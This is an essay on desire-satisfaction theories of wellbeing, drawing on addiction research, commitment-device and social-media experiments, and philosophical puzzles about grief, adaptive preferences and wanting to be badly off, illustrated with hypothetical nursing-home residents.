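Becker and Murphy assume that what a smoker gets from each cigarette is worth its full cost. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge think that in some addicts the pull of a drug grows while the pleasure it gives stays the same or declines. They call this pull "wanting", in quotation marks. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes a warning that this pull differs from everyday wanting because it need not involve a conscious goal.

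Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that in the 1980s they, like most researchers, thought the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge measured pleasure in rats by their facial expressions, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. He expected rats without dopamine to stop enjoying sugar. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank on their own, but when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as usual.

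Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, tried the reverse. They trained rats to press one of two levers for sugar pellets and, in separate sessions, to associate a 30-second light with free sugar. Then they injected amphetamine, which boosts dopamine, into the brain's nucleus accumbens and watched what the rats did when the light came on. The rats got no sugar during this test, and pressing the lever did not affect the light. The rats had never pressed the lever with the light on before, so they could not have been repeating a habit.

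The light made the rats press the sugar lever more, and amphetamine strengthened this effect. But when Wyvell and Berridge gave rats sugar and watched their faces, amphetamine did not increase their signs of pleasure, even at doses that had made them press more. Someone who saw only the lever pressing would probably have concluded that the drug made sugar taste better.

According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated drug use can do something similar in vulnerable people, making their dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and to anything they associate with it, such as a place or time of day. The change can last for months or years after they stop, which would help explain why people relapse long after withdrawal is over. The theory covers only some users. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and they accept that many people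 take drugs for pleasure, for company or to relieve distress.

In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low to feel or to have a measurable effect on the heart. The users said that both buttons were worthless, and often insisted that they had tried each equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. If choices reveal preferences, these people preferred cocaine without knowing it, but it is hard to see how a helper would benefit them by supplying more.

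Robinson and Berridge agree with the older explanation of addiction that many addicts keep taking a drug to avoid withdrawal, but they say that people also relapse when they feel no distress, and that cocaine is addictive although withdrawal from it can be mild. So Daniel can't tell from the number of cigarettes Margaret smokes whether she is enjoying them, relieving her distress or responding to the sight of the packet. Pleasure and relief would each benefit her, but responding to the packet might do her no more good than turning on radios does Quinn's man.

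### Cravings that do not respond to experience

In February 2022, nearly a hundred people in Buenos Aires took cocaine from a batch that contained traces of a far more dangerous drug. Twenty-four died and another seventy were hospitalized. Three survivors were back in hospital the day after their discharge because they had used what was left of the same batch. In *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction*, Burdman assumes that they were addicted and asks why they would still want the cocaine.

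Burdman doubts that addicts give in because their desire is irresistible, or even extremely strong. They can usually refrain given a good enough incentive, and when researchers ask them to rate their cravings, the average is rarely near the top of the scale. Strength alone doesn't make a desire addictive either. A tennis player may want to win her first big tournament more than anything without that desire threatening her control over what she does.

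Burdman thinks addictive desires stand out because they are so hard to weaken. He describes Emilio, who loved hunting with his father as a boy, came to think it was wrong, and gradually lost the urge to go. In another example, Ann longed to see a heavy metal concert, but when she went, she hated the noise and the crowd. If she had an equally bad time at the next few, we would expect her to stop wanting to go. Addictive desires often survive both changes of mind and bad experiences. One drinker in a study that Burdman cites would wake up hung over and vomiting, and then drink again.

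An addict's desire for a drug persists for years and returns many times a day. Each time, it draws attention to reasons for using the drug, so even someone firmly committed to quitting keeps reconsidering them. Resisting takes effort, and the more often someone has to resist, the more likely they are to fail. For this reason, Burdman thinks addicts respond less well to their reasons for stopping, even when they know those reasons well.

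Mild cravings can lead someone to smoke often if there are enough of them. Suppose Margaret has thirty mild cravings a day and a 97 per cent chance of resisting each one. If the cravings are independent, her chance of getting through a day without smoking is 0.97³⁰, or about 40 per cent. She would smoke on about six days in ten, and someone who knew only this would probably think she had a strong desire to smoke.

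Burdman's account also affects how much a helper can infer when someone keeps coming back for more. If Ann buys a ticket to her fifth concert, that is good evidence that she enjoyed the first four, because otherwise she would have lost interest. It is much weaker evidence if she would still have wanted to go after four miserable evenings. As Shaw argued, it makes sense to follow our attractions because they normally adjust to how things turn out. Burdman grants that Robinson and Berridge's evidence comes mainly from animals, but a significant group of addicts report that the drug stopped being pleasurable after a honeymoon period.

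### Paying to have fewer options

If addicts are carrying out plans they endorse, they should not be willing to pay for help resisting their addiction. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers a savings account in which they deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity.

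Eleven per cent of the smokers offered an account opened one. Smokers randomly chosen to receive the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer had no effect on those who declined it, the account raised the chance of passing by about 27 points (3 ÷ 0.11) among those who accepted. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts online and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

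The smokers who signed up risked losing their savings in exchange for nothing but pressure to quit. This is hard to explain if they were already smoking exactly as much as they wanted to over time. But the refusals are not good evidence that the other 89 per cent were happy to smoke. Some may have been sure they would fail the test, or had no money to spare.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran the largest test of this kind on phone use, an American experiment reported in *Digital Addiction*. In the spring of 2020 they recruited about 2,000 adults through Facebook and Instagram ads, and 1,938 completed the study. Each participant installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

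A random quarter of them could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments ended, they still used the apps less than the control group, by 19 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the three after that. Using the apps less had made people want them less, as one would expect of a habit.

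A separate random group, 60 per cent of the participants, could set daily time limits for their apps. In most cases they could not override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

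The results do not fit Becker and Murphy's theory well. Participants due to receive the bonus knew about it three weeks ahead, and a far-sighted person would have started breaking the habit straight away. They correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, but their early reduction was only 12 per cent of what the model predicts for someone who takes those effects fully into account. The control group also kept underestimating their future phone use, by about 4 per cent, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average and offered a reward for accuracy.

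Allcott and colleagues model temptation with one extra term. The night before, a person values an evening's phone use at u. When the evening comes, she chooses as if its value were u + γx, where x is how much she uses the phone and γ is the strength of the temptation. Fitting this model to their results, they estimate that people would use the apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, a 31 per cent reduction, if γ were zero. Self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

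Mariana Carrera and other economists have challenged this sort of evidence, finding that people may accept commitment contracts because they are confused or because they think the experimenter wants them to. Allcott and colleagues reply that one-off confusion would not lead people to keep setting limits for twelve weeks. Some participants also valued the bonus at more than they expected to earn from it, and demand for the limits was higher among people who reported more trouble controlling their use. This is a good answer to the charge of confusion, but a less complete answer to the worry about pleasing the experimenter, because the surveys asked people how much they would ideally use each app and then encouraged them to set limits to match.

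The same economists, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, returned to the results six years later in *Digital addiction* (2026). They acknowledge that the platforms have changed a great deal since 2020, particularly through short videos, and that the sample did not represent American adults. They also report two studies in which people deactivated their accounts. Four weeks without Facebook improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, and five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05. These effects are small, and they are not independent confirmation because Allcott and Gentzkow also worked on the first study.

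Even without temptation, someone may stay on a platform only because all her friends are there, and would be glad if it closed. Her daily visits show that she prefers using it to being left out, but not that she is glad the platform exists. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Leonardo Bursztyn and others (2025), who found that people can value their own use of a platform and still be worse off because it exists.

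### Inferring utilities from choices

Economists and engineers who infer preferences from choices often use a model that allows for mistakes. People usually choose what is better for them, but not always, and they are more likely to go wrong when the options are close. In the most common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(b × utility). For two options, A and B,

P(A) = e^(bU(A)) / (e^(bU(A)) + e^(bU(B)))

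The number b measures how closely choices follow utility. If b is 0, the person might as well toss a coin, and as b grows she becomes almost certain to choose the better option. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B and taking logarithms gives

U(A) − U(B) = ln(P(A)/P(B)) / b

so an observer can calculate the difference in utility from how often the person chooses each option.

Suppose Priya has a video app on her phone. When it is in front of her in the evening, she opens it 95 times out of 100. The odds are 19 to 1, so the model implies that opening it is better for her by ln 19 / b, about 2.94/b. But when she can set a blocker for the following evening, she sets it 80 times out of 100. The odds are 4 to 1, so the model implies that having the app is worse for her by ln 4 / b, about 1.39/b.

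The two conclusions can't both be right if the app has one fixed value for her. Random mistakes don't explain the conflict either. As long as b is positive, the better option is the more likely choice, so under the model an option she takes 95 times out of 100 can't be a mistake. If b differed between the two situations, the gaps would change in size, but one would still favour the app and the other the blocker.

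An analyst could say, as Allcott and colleagues would, that Priya's real preference is the one she acts on the night before, and that temptation adds 2.94/b + 1.39/b = 4.33/b to the app's appeal when it is in front of her. Another could say that her real preference is the one she acts on in the evening, and that guilt subtracts 4.33/b from the app's value when she plans ahead. Both accounts predict the same choices, so data on what Priya chooses can't show which choice is the mistake. Someone has to decide that on other grounds, such as how she feels afterwards.

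An analyst who treats all of Priya's choices alike in effect favours the desire she has more chances to act on. Suppose the records contain 2,000 occasions when she could open the app and 100 nights when she could block it. She opened it 1,900 times and left it unblocked on 20 nights, so she chose the app 1,920 times out of 2,100, which implies a gap of about 2.37/b in its favour. The 80 nights when she blocked it barely affect the result, because she had twenty times as many chances to open it. If the urge to open the app returns every few minutes, as Burdman says addictive desires do, its frequency alone will make it dominate the records.

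### Feeds that learn from what people click

Social media companies have far more data of this kind than any experimenter, and they use it to choose what people see next. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan model a user who has both impulsive preferences, triggered by whatever is on the screen, and reflective preferences about whether her time is well spent. The company sees only how much she consumes, so it can't tell whether she stayed because the posts were good or because they were hard to stop looking at.

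In a simplified example with invented numbers, Priya reads ten posts on one feed, each worth one unit more to her than the time it takes, and leaves satisfied, having gained ten units. On another feed, each post is worth half a unit less than the time it takes, but has a 95 per cent chance of drawing her into the next. She reads 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 posts on average and loses ten units. A company that ranks posts by engagement would choose the second feed, since she reads twice as much. If she sees what is happening, she may delete the app, which would hurt the company too.

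In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter to compare what users engage with and what they say they want. They asked users about the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm picked for them and the posts they would have seen if the newest came first. The algorithm showed them more emotional posts and more hostility towards their political opponents. Users said such posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

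People can spend a lot of time on something without it being bad for them. Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features, which people use but would rather not have if they could choose in advance, from features that are merely engaging, which people would happily choose again. Both increase the time people spend on an app, so that time can't be used to tell them apart. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial. Allcott and colleagues think that courts and lawmakers need more research on how to distinguish the two kinds of feature. Researchers could give people the option of switching a feature off for the following week and see how many do.

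### When people's stated wishes mislead

A helper who distrusts Priya's clicks could instead ask her what she wants, or go by her wishes about her own desires. But people may say they want to use their phones less because they hear others say it. Someone who has read a dozen articles about phones ruining our attention may feel she ought to disapprove of an hour of videos she enjoys. In the 2020 experiment, about 40 per cent of participants said they would ideally cut their use by more than a fifth, and about 42 per cent wanted no change. Most said their phones made their lives better.

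Shame can have the same effect. Burdman describes how addicts often feel shame and guilt after giving in, and a person who is ashamed of something may condemn it more harshly than she has reason to. He also points out that when a desire conflicts with a judgement, a rational person would sometimes change the judgement. Heathwood's woman with the severe upbringing may sincerely wish that she didn't love dancing, but a helper who locked away her shoes would make her life worse.

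People can also be ignorant of how things will turn out. The participants who cut their use by 56 minutes a day reported that they could concentrate better. Their overall wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, but their happiness, satisfaction with life, anxiety and depression did not clearly change. So people who expected cutting down to help them concentrate were probably right, but those who expected to be much happier were probably wrong, at least over the few weeks of the experiment. Ignorance can also lead people to keep a habit. Burdman cites a study in which heavy coffee drinkers were especially reluctant to believe reports that caffeine was bad for them.

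Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced echo chambers, because people tended to say they wanted posts from their own side. That is an improvement for a user who just wants a pleasant evening, but perhaps not for one who also wants to understand people on the other side.

Stated wishes can still be useful. Allcott and colleagues gave some participants phone-use limits that they could override only after a delay of two, five or twenty minutes. The theory was that temptation fades quickly, so a choice made after a short wait is closer to what the person wants on the whole. Similarly, if shame or conformity may have influenced what someone said, a helper can ask again once the other people have left. Suppose Margaret tells Daniel on Sunday afternoon, with her daughter beside her, that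 he must not bring her any more cigarettes, however much she begs. He might reasonably wait until Monday morning and ask her whether she meant it.

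## Desires that cannot be satisfied

Some desires cannot be satisfied, even when everybody knows what the person wants. When Daniel isn't sure what Margaret wants, he can wait until Monday and ask her again, but waiting doesn't help with these desires. A mother wants her dead son back. A man wants a fifth more money than he has, and will want a fifth more again when he gets it. Someone else wants his life to go badly, but on the desire-satisfaction theory, getting what he wants would make it go better. These people need different kinds of help, and their desires cause different problems for the theory.

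### Wanting a dead son back

Ruth lives down the corridor from Margaret. Ruth's only son, Peter, died in January. She wants him back, though she knows that nobody can change what happened.

On the dispositional theory, this is a desire and not a mere wish, even though Ruth isn't doing anything about it, because she would do almost anything she believed would work. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, describes a desire as dividing the ways the world could be into those a person wants and those she doesn't. Ruth's desire is hopeless, but it makes sense because she can easily divide them this way: she wants the ones with Peter in them. Nobody could do this for the desire that this very desire go unsatisfied, so Skow denies that anyone can have that desire, even someone who has paid a hypnotist to implant it and believes that it worked.

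Ruth's desire may still be irrational. *The Desire Machine* lists some plausible rules for keeping one's desires coherent, including Robert Nozick's rule that nobody should desire what she knows is impossible. Donald Gustafson called grief irrational for a similar reason, because he thought it combines a belief that a loss is irreparable with a desire that it not be. In *Grief's Rationality, Backward and Forward*, Cholbi (2016) rejects Gustafson's account and argues that grief is neither rational nor irrational by its nature. In *On the Appropriateness of Grief to its Object*, Ratcliffe, Richardson and Millar (2023) think such charges rest on mistaken assumptions about what grief is about, and lose their force once we consider how grief unfolds over time. Whoever is right, Ruth has no false belief for Daniel to correct.

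Whether she has any reason to try to get Peter back is a separate question. Schroeder's definition of a reason seems to imply that she has a reason to raise the dead, since doing so would promote what she wants. Streumer (2010) argues in *Reasons, impossibility and efficient steps* that a person can't have a reason to do something if it is impossible that she will do it. He is replying to Ulrike Heuer, who thinks a person can have such a reason as long as she can take efficient steps towards doing it. On Heuer's view, a researcher might have a reason to cure a disease that she won't live to cure, because she can do some of the work.

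Streumer's (2019) "argument from crazy reasons" is that if people could have reasons to do impossible things, they would have some very strange ones. Ruth would have a reason to travel back to January and get Peter to hospital a day sooner. Heuer's condition avoids this result, because Ruth can't take even one step towards travelling back in time. So if a medium offers to bring Peter back for £200 a sitting, Ruth has no reason to try on either philosopher's view. She might find the sittings comforting, but that would be a reason to seek comfort rather than to try to bring Peter back.

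Peter's death may have affected some of Ruth's other desires differently. She had been knitting him a scarf and wanted him to like it. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) discusses a proposal by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley that some desires apply only under a condition, and are cancelled rather than frustrated if it fails. A child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas doesn't seem to suffer a frustrated desire every year. Perhaps Ruth only ever wanted Peter to like the scarf if he was there to wear it. If so, his death cancelled that desire, and it neither raises nor lowers her total. But her desire to have him back doesn't depend on his being alive, so it still lowers her total.

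Suppose this desire has a strength of 10. Ruth also wants the pain to stop (6) and company on Sundays, when Peter used to visit (3). The table shows her total on the summative theory if Daniel does nothing and if he tries each of four kinds of help. It treats the effects of each kind of help as separate, although in practice they would overlap.

| What Daniel does | Having Peter back | Less pain | Company | Total |
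|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | −6 | −3 | −19 |
| Eases the pain | −10 | +6 | −3 | −7 |
| Finds her company on Sundays | −10 | −6 | +3 | −13 |
| Gets her to want Peter back less (strength 4) | −4 | −6 | −3 | −13 |
| Makes her believe Peter is alive | −10 | +6 | −3 | −7 |

She wants Peter back, and nothing Daniel does can satisfy that desire and turn the −10 into +10. Sunday visitors can replace Peter's company, but she wants Peter himself. Weakening her desire raises the total, but if wanting Peter back is part of loving him, weakening it may also destroy something valuable.

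Versions of the case in the last row occur in real nursing homes. Suppose Ruth's memory is failing and she sometimes asks when Peter is coming. Daniel tells her that Peter is at work. She brightens, and when the manager gives her a questionnaire, she says she has everything she wants. Her reported satisfaction has gone up, because people can only report what they believe. But her desire is as frustrated as before, because she wanted Peter to be alive and he isn't.

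On the summative theory, the lie helps Ruth only by relieving her pain. If Daniel could ease the pain without lying, she would gain just as much, or more if she also wants to know the truth about her son. Suppose this desire has a strength of 7. Her total is then −19 + 7 = −12 if Daniel does nothing, −7 + 7 = 0 if he eases the pain honestly, and −7 − 7 = −14 if he lies. So the lie leaves her worse off than doing nothing would, although it gives the best result on the questionnaire.

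Telling her the truth each time isn't obviously right either, if she forgets and has to hear the news again the next day. Daniel could ask her what Peter was like as a boy, which might calm her without misleading her.

### Always wanting a fifth more

Samir earns £100 a day and wants £120. When he gets £120, he wants £144. After ten such rises, he earns £619 and wants £743.

Suppose each of these desires has a strength of 5. Adding them up over the years gives ten satisfied desires and one frustrated one, for a total of 50 − 5 = +45. Measuring only Samir's frustration today gives −5, the same as on the first day. He has always wanted a fifth more than he has, so the gap has grown from £20 to £124.

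Which figure is right depends on when a desire counts. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a version of the theory on which getting something benefits a person only while he still wants it. This version excludes the benefit of what Henry Sidgwick called Dead Sea apples, which turn to dust and ashes when we get them. Heathwood's example is a gadget from a late-night infomercial that the buyer no longer wants when it arrives. On this version, if Samir stops wanting £120 the moment he has it, none of his ten successes counts and his total is −5.

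But Samir would be very upset if someone cut his pay. Mariqueo-Russell points out in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* that people often have strong desires to keep what they have, such as a job, but rarely feel these desires until something threatens what they have. If Samir wants to keep his present income with a strength of 8, his total is 8 − 5 = +3. His total was also +3 when he earned £100, so by this count ten pay rises have not made him any better off.

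How we describe Samir's desire also matters. He can get any of the particular sums he wants, but if he has wanted all along to earn more than he does, nothing could satisfy him. Mariqueo-Russell argues that how much a desire counts should depend on both how long a person has held it and its average strength over that time. On such a view, a lifelong desire to have more could outweigh many year-long desires for particular sums. Samir's life could therefore count as going well on one description and badly on the other, although he would ask for the same pay rises on either.

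Most people don't seem to be quite like Samir. From the 1970s, the Dutch economist Bernard van Praag and his colleagues asked people what household income they would call sufficient, good or bad. Richer people named higher figures, but estimates vary on how much higher. A typical estimate is that the figures rise by about 6 per cent for every 10 per cent of extra income. At that rate, Samir would want about 12 per cent more after his first rise and about 7 per cent more after his second, and he would stop wanting more at about £158. However, naming an income as sufficient isn't the same as wanting it, and many of these estimates compare different people instead of following the same people as they get richer.

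Rising aspirations are also a leading explanation of a puzzle that Richard Easterlin described in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974). Richer Americans reported being happier than poorer Americans, but Americans in 1970 were not clearly happier than in the late 1940s, although average incomes had risen a great deal. Easterlin later argued that people's aspirations had risen along with their incomes. Alois Stutzer (2004) found some support for this in Swiss surveys, where people with higher income aspirations were less satisfied with their lives than others on the same income.

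Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) disputed that the puzzle existed. Using data from many more countries, they found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, by about as much as one would expect from comparing rich and poor people within a country. They found no income above which more money stopped making a difference. They accepted that the United States had become richer without becoming happier, but regarded it as an exception.

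Lotteries make a better test, because chance decides who gets the money. In 1978 Philip Brickman and his colleagues compared 22 lottery winners with 22 other people and found almost no difference in happiness. The winners averaged 4.0 on a five-point scale and the others 3.8. The sample was far too small to show that winners soon get used to their money, though many people drew that conclusion. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed a much larger group of Swedish lottery players between five and 22 years after a draw. Bigger prizes had made people more satisfied with their lives, and this effect showed no sign of fading, but the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

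People probably adapt to extra money, but not completely. It is hard to tell whether rising aspirations affect people's lives or only how they answer surveys. Samir may rate his life seven out of ten at £100 and again at £619 because his standard for a seven has risen. If his first rise allowed him to heat his flat, he is warmer even if he now wants more. Someone who measured only his present frustration would miss this and might conclude that paying him more was pointless.

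### Wanting to be badly off

Heathwood discusses a man who feels so guilty about his past crimes that he looks for a hard, boring and unimportant job to punish himself. He finds one and is miserable. Getting what he wanted was plainly bad for him, and critics think the desire-satisfaction theory can't explain why.

Heathwood thinks that a bored man's desire to be badly off can be satisfied. To be bored is to want to be doing something else, so the man's days are full of frustrated desires. Suppose that these add up to −30 and that his desire to be badly off, if satisfied, adds 10. His total is then −20, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied. Its satisfaction is good for him in itself, but it can never outweigh his frustrations, because if it did, he would not be badly off and the desire would not be satisfied. Heathwood calls such a desire "necessarily all-things-considered defective".

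This explanation works if the man is miserable enough. Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, imagines a life closer to neutral. Epimenides has only two desires. He wants an apple, with a strength of 5, and doesn't get it. He also wants his life to go badly, with a strength of 10. A life goes badly if its total welfare is below zero.

If his desire to be badly off is satisfied, his total is −5 + 10 = +5, so his life goes well, which means the desire isn't satisfied. If the desire is frustrated, his total is −5 − 10 = −15, so his life goes badly, which means the desire is satisfied. The theory therefore implies that his life goes badly if and only if it doesn't.

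The example gives Epimenides only two desires to keep the arithmetic simple. More generally, suppose F is the total for all of a person's other desires and s is the strength of his desire to be badly off. He can consistently be badly off only if F + s is below zero, and not badly off only if F − s is zero or more. Neither is possible if F is at least −s but less than s. When s is 10, Epimenides's F of −5 is in this range, but the guilty man's F of −30 is not.

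A desire theorist might say that wanting to be badly off is unworthy and shouldn't count. Bradley responds with Jeff, who has done some very bad things and, when his sense of justice is strong, wants to suffer for them. We might think better of him for this. The desire theorist might also reply that Jeff wants to suffer only because justice requires it, and that only desires for something for its own sake should count. But then Jeff has a desire for justice that is satisfied only if his life goes badly, and the same paradox arises.

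Excluding desires about one's whole life doesn't help either. Bradley imagines a man who lives for two days. His only desire on Tuesday is that Wednesday not go well, and his only desire on Wednesday is that Tuesday went well. If his Tuesday desire is satisfied, Tuesday goes well, which satisfies his Wednesday desire. So Wednesday goes well, and his Tuesday desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, the same reasoning shows that it is satisfied. Skow gives a similar case with two people, where the first wants the second to be well off and the second wants the first to be badly off. It is hard to believe that two people couldn't have these desires.

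Heathwood replies that everyone faces the paradox, because it arises without any theory of welfare. If someone wants, with a strength of 10, to have more frustration than satisfaction, and the satisfaction and frustration of his other desires add up to −6, the same contradiction follows. Perhaps this shows that nobody can have such a desire. Bradley responds that wanting one's desires to be mostly frustrated may well be paradoxical, but wanting one's life to go badly is paradoxical only if the desire-satisfaction theory is true. Skow describes a self-loathing man in a bar who says that he doesn't know which theory of welfare is correct but wants his welfare to be negative. It would be implausible to tell him that he doesn't want this.

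Skow's own solution is to let desires be satisfied to different degrees. Someone who wants to run a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01 has come very close to what she wanted. Let d be the degree to which Epimenides's desire to be badly off is satisfied, from 1 (completely satisfied) to −1 (completely frustrated). Let W be his welfare, which can range from −M to M. In Skow's simplest version, d falls steadily as W rises, so that d = −W/M. Applied to Bradley's numbers, this gives

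W = −5 + 10 × (−W/M)

and therefore

W = −5M/(M + 10).

If M is 100, W is about −4.5 and d is about 0.05. So Epimenides is badly off, his desire to be badly off is slightly satisfied, and this makes him slightly less badly off than he would otherwise be. Some value of W solves the equation as long as d falls without sudden jumps as W rises, even if the relationship between them isn't a straight line.

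This removes the contradiction, but the answer depends on how quickly d changes. If the desire were already completely satisfied at −5 and completely frustrated at +5, his welfare would be about −1.7 instead of −4.5. Nothing about Epimenides seems to settle which figure is right. Skow also has to deny that anyone can have a desire to be badly off that is completely satisfied just below zero and not satisfied at all at zero. He doubts that people can tell by reflection whether their desires have such a sharp cut-off. Denying that such desires exist seems much easier to accept than denying that self-loathing people want to be badly off.

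Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, argues that moving to a related theory doesn't solve the problem. Some philosophers base a person's wellbeing on what he judges to be good for him. They can set aside the Epimenides case, because it makes no sense for him to judge that something's being bad for him is itself good for him. But Davies imagines Pythagoras, who thinks the number ten is somehow bad. He judges it good for him that no more than nine of his judgements about what is good for him are satisfied. Exactly nine others are satisfied. If this one is satisfied too, the total is ten, so it isn't satisfied. If it isn't satisfied, the total is nine, so it is. The same problem arises if he simply wants fewer than ten of his desires to be satisfied. Skow's solution is less natural here, because "fewer than ten" looks like a sharp cut-off.

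Someone who wanted to help the guilty man would need to know why he wants to suffer, but wouldn't need to solve the paradox. If he feels that he owes something to the people he hurt, he could try to make it up to them, which might satisfy him better than years of tedious work. If he simply loathes himself, finding him an even worse job would satisfy one desire by frustrating most of his others.

### Giving up the desire

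If nothing can satisfy a desire, a person may do best to lose it. On the summative theory, losing a frustrated desire of strength 10 takes her from −10 to 0, while satisfying it would take her to +10. Ruth can't reach +10, so 0 is the best she can do as far as this desire goes. On Fehige's view that only frustration counts, losing the desire would be as good for her as satisfying it.

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus taught that people make themselves miserable by wanting things that aren't up to them. He advised them to want events to happen as they do. When they kiss their child, he said, they should remind themselves that the child is mortal, so that they won't be distraught if it dies. A Stoic could still pursue goals. Cicero reports a Stoic comparison with an archer who does all he can to aim straight but doesn't make his happiness depend on hitting the target. Samir could likewise focus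 his desires on doing his job well, which is largely up to him, and treat a pay rise as welcome but not essential.

Buddhist teachers also trace suffering to craving. In a well-known story, a woman called Kisa Gotami carries her dead child from house to house, asking for medicine. The Buddha tells her to bring him mustard seeds from a house where nobody has died. She can't find one, and she comes to accept that her child is dead. The Buddha has helped her to stop looking for medicine, without giving her any or pretending that he could. Buddhists usually distinguish craving from other motives, such as wanting to help someone, so they don't recommend getting rid of every desire.

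Someone who got rid of every desire would have none left to be frustrated, but *The Desire Machine* points out that she would be better off gaining some. Bradley imagines someone who reads a lot of Epicurus, rids herself of most of her desires, and then regrets it and wants some of them back. A desire theorist should say that her life goes better if she gets them back, because those desires could be satisfied and she would also have satisfied her desire to recover them.

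Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people form them by adjusting to what is available. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the standard for a just society if a lack of opportunities has already shaped those wants.

Suppose the nursing home is short of staff. In October another resident, Joyce, asks every day to go into the garden, and nobody has time to take her. By February she has stopped asking and says she never cared much for gardens. If her desire had a strength of 6, her total has risen from −6 to 0, although nobody has done anything for her. Taking her out in a wheelchair for half an hour would have raised it to +6. But a helper who looks only at her current desires now has no reason to take her out. If the staff get used to this,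 they will do little for residents with low expectations.

The economist Amartya Sen gave an example of how people's own reports can hide deprivation. In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. Sen thought the widows were, if anything, more deprived, and had come to accept their condition. Although the survey asked about health rather than desires, a government that relied on such answers would have sent its doctors to the men.

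Elster distinguished the fox's change of mind from what he called character planning, in which people deliberately change their own desires, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The fox stops wanting the grapes without choosing to or noticing, and he ends up with a low opinion of grapes he has never tasted. Someone who gives up a desire deliberately can still admit that the thing was worth having. But giving it up deliberately doesn't show that her situation is fair. An enslaved person who follows Epictetus's advice may suffer less, but his enslavers still owe him his freedom.

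A desire can fit a person's circumstances and still be trustworthy. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised the habit of dismissing disabled people as having adaptive preferences when they say they are content with their lives. They may know something about their lives that other people don't. Growing up also involves giving up desires, and many people are right to stop wanting to be astronauts. *The Desire Machine* points out that if we judged every change by the desires a person had before it, we would have to conclude that people should have kept their childhood desires.

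Elster suggested a better test, which is whether the person is free to have what she says she doesn't want. If Joyce can go into the garden whenever she likes and still stays indoors, the lack of staff no longer explains her preference. Daniel might have to offer more than once, because someone the staff have refused all winter may say no out of habit. If she goes out and enjoys it, the desire was worth reviving, but if she goes out twice and asks to come in, he can believe that she prefers to stay indoors.

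No such test is possible for Ruth, since nobody can offer her Peter. Letting go is also safer for her, because she can't be giving up something she could have got with a little effort. It might be enough for her to stop expecting his car on Sundays, even if she still wants him back, and Daniel could help by arranging something else for those mornings. Samir can get what he wants, but he has good evidence from ten pay rises that he won't be content with the next one, so he would probably lose little by caring less about it.

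Joyce lost more when she stopped wanting to go out, because she could have gone and because other people found her resignation convenient. A helper can easily mistake what is inconvenient for what is impossible. Before Daniel encourages a resident to accept that she can't go out, he should check whether she could go if he pushed her wheelchair.

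## Pain and love, where wanting is part of the value

Losing a desire that nobody can satisfy is sometimes the best a person can do, but she can also lose something valuable with it. Margaret's son Michael has lost his job and his marriage, and has started drinking. She wants him to be all right. She can do very little for him from the nursing home, and she lies awake worrying. If Daniel got her to stop caring, she would have one fewer frustrated desire and would sleep better, but few people would call that a kindness.

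Her desire is a value-constituting desire, a term that covers two kinds. Some desires help make their object good or bad for the person who has them. Margaret has arthritis in her hands, and according to one theory the burning in her fingers is painful only because she wants it to stop. Other desires are part of something valuable, whether or not anyone satisfies them. Wanting Michael to do well is part of loving him, even while he is doing badly.

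Margaret would no longer be in pain if she stopped minding the burning in her fingers, just as she would no longer love Michael if she stopped caring what happened to him.

### What makes a sensation painful

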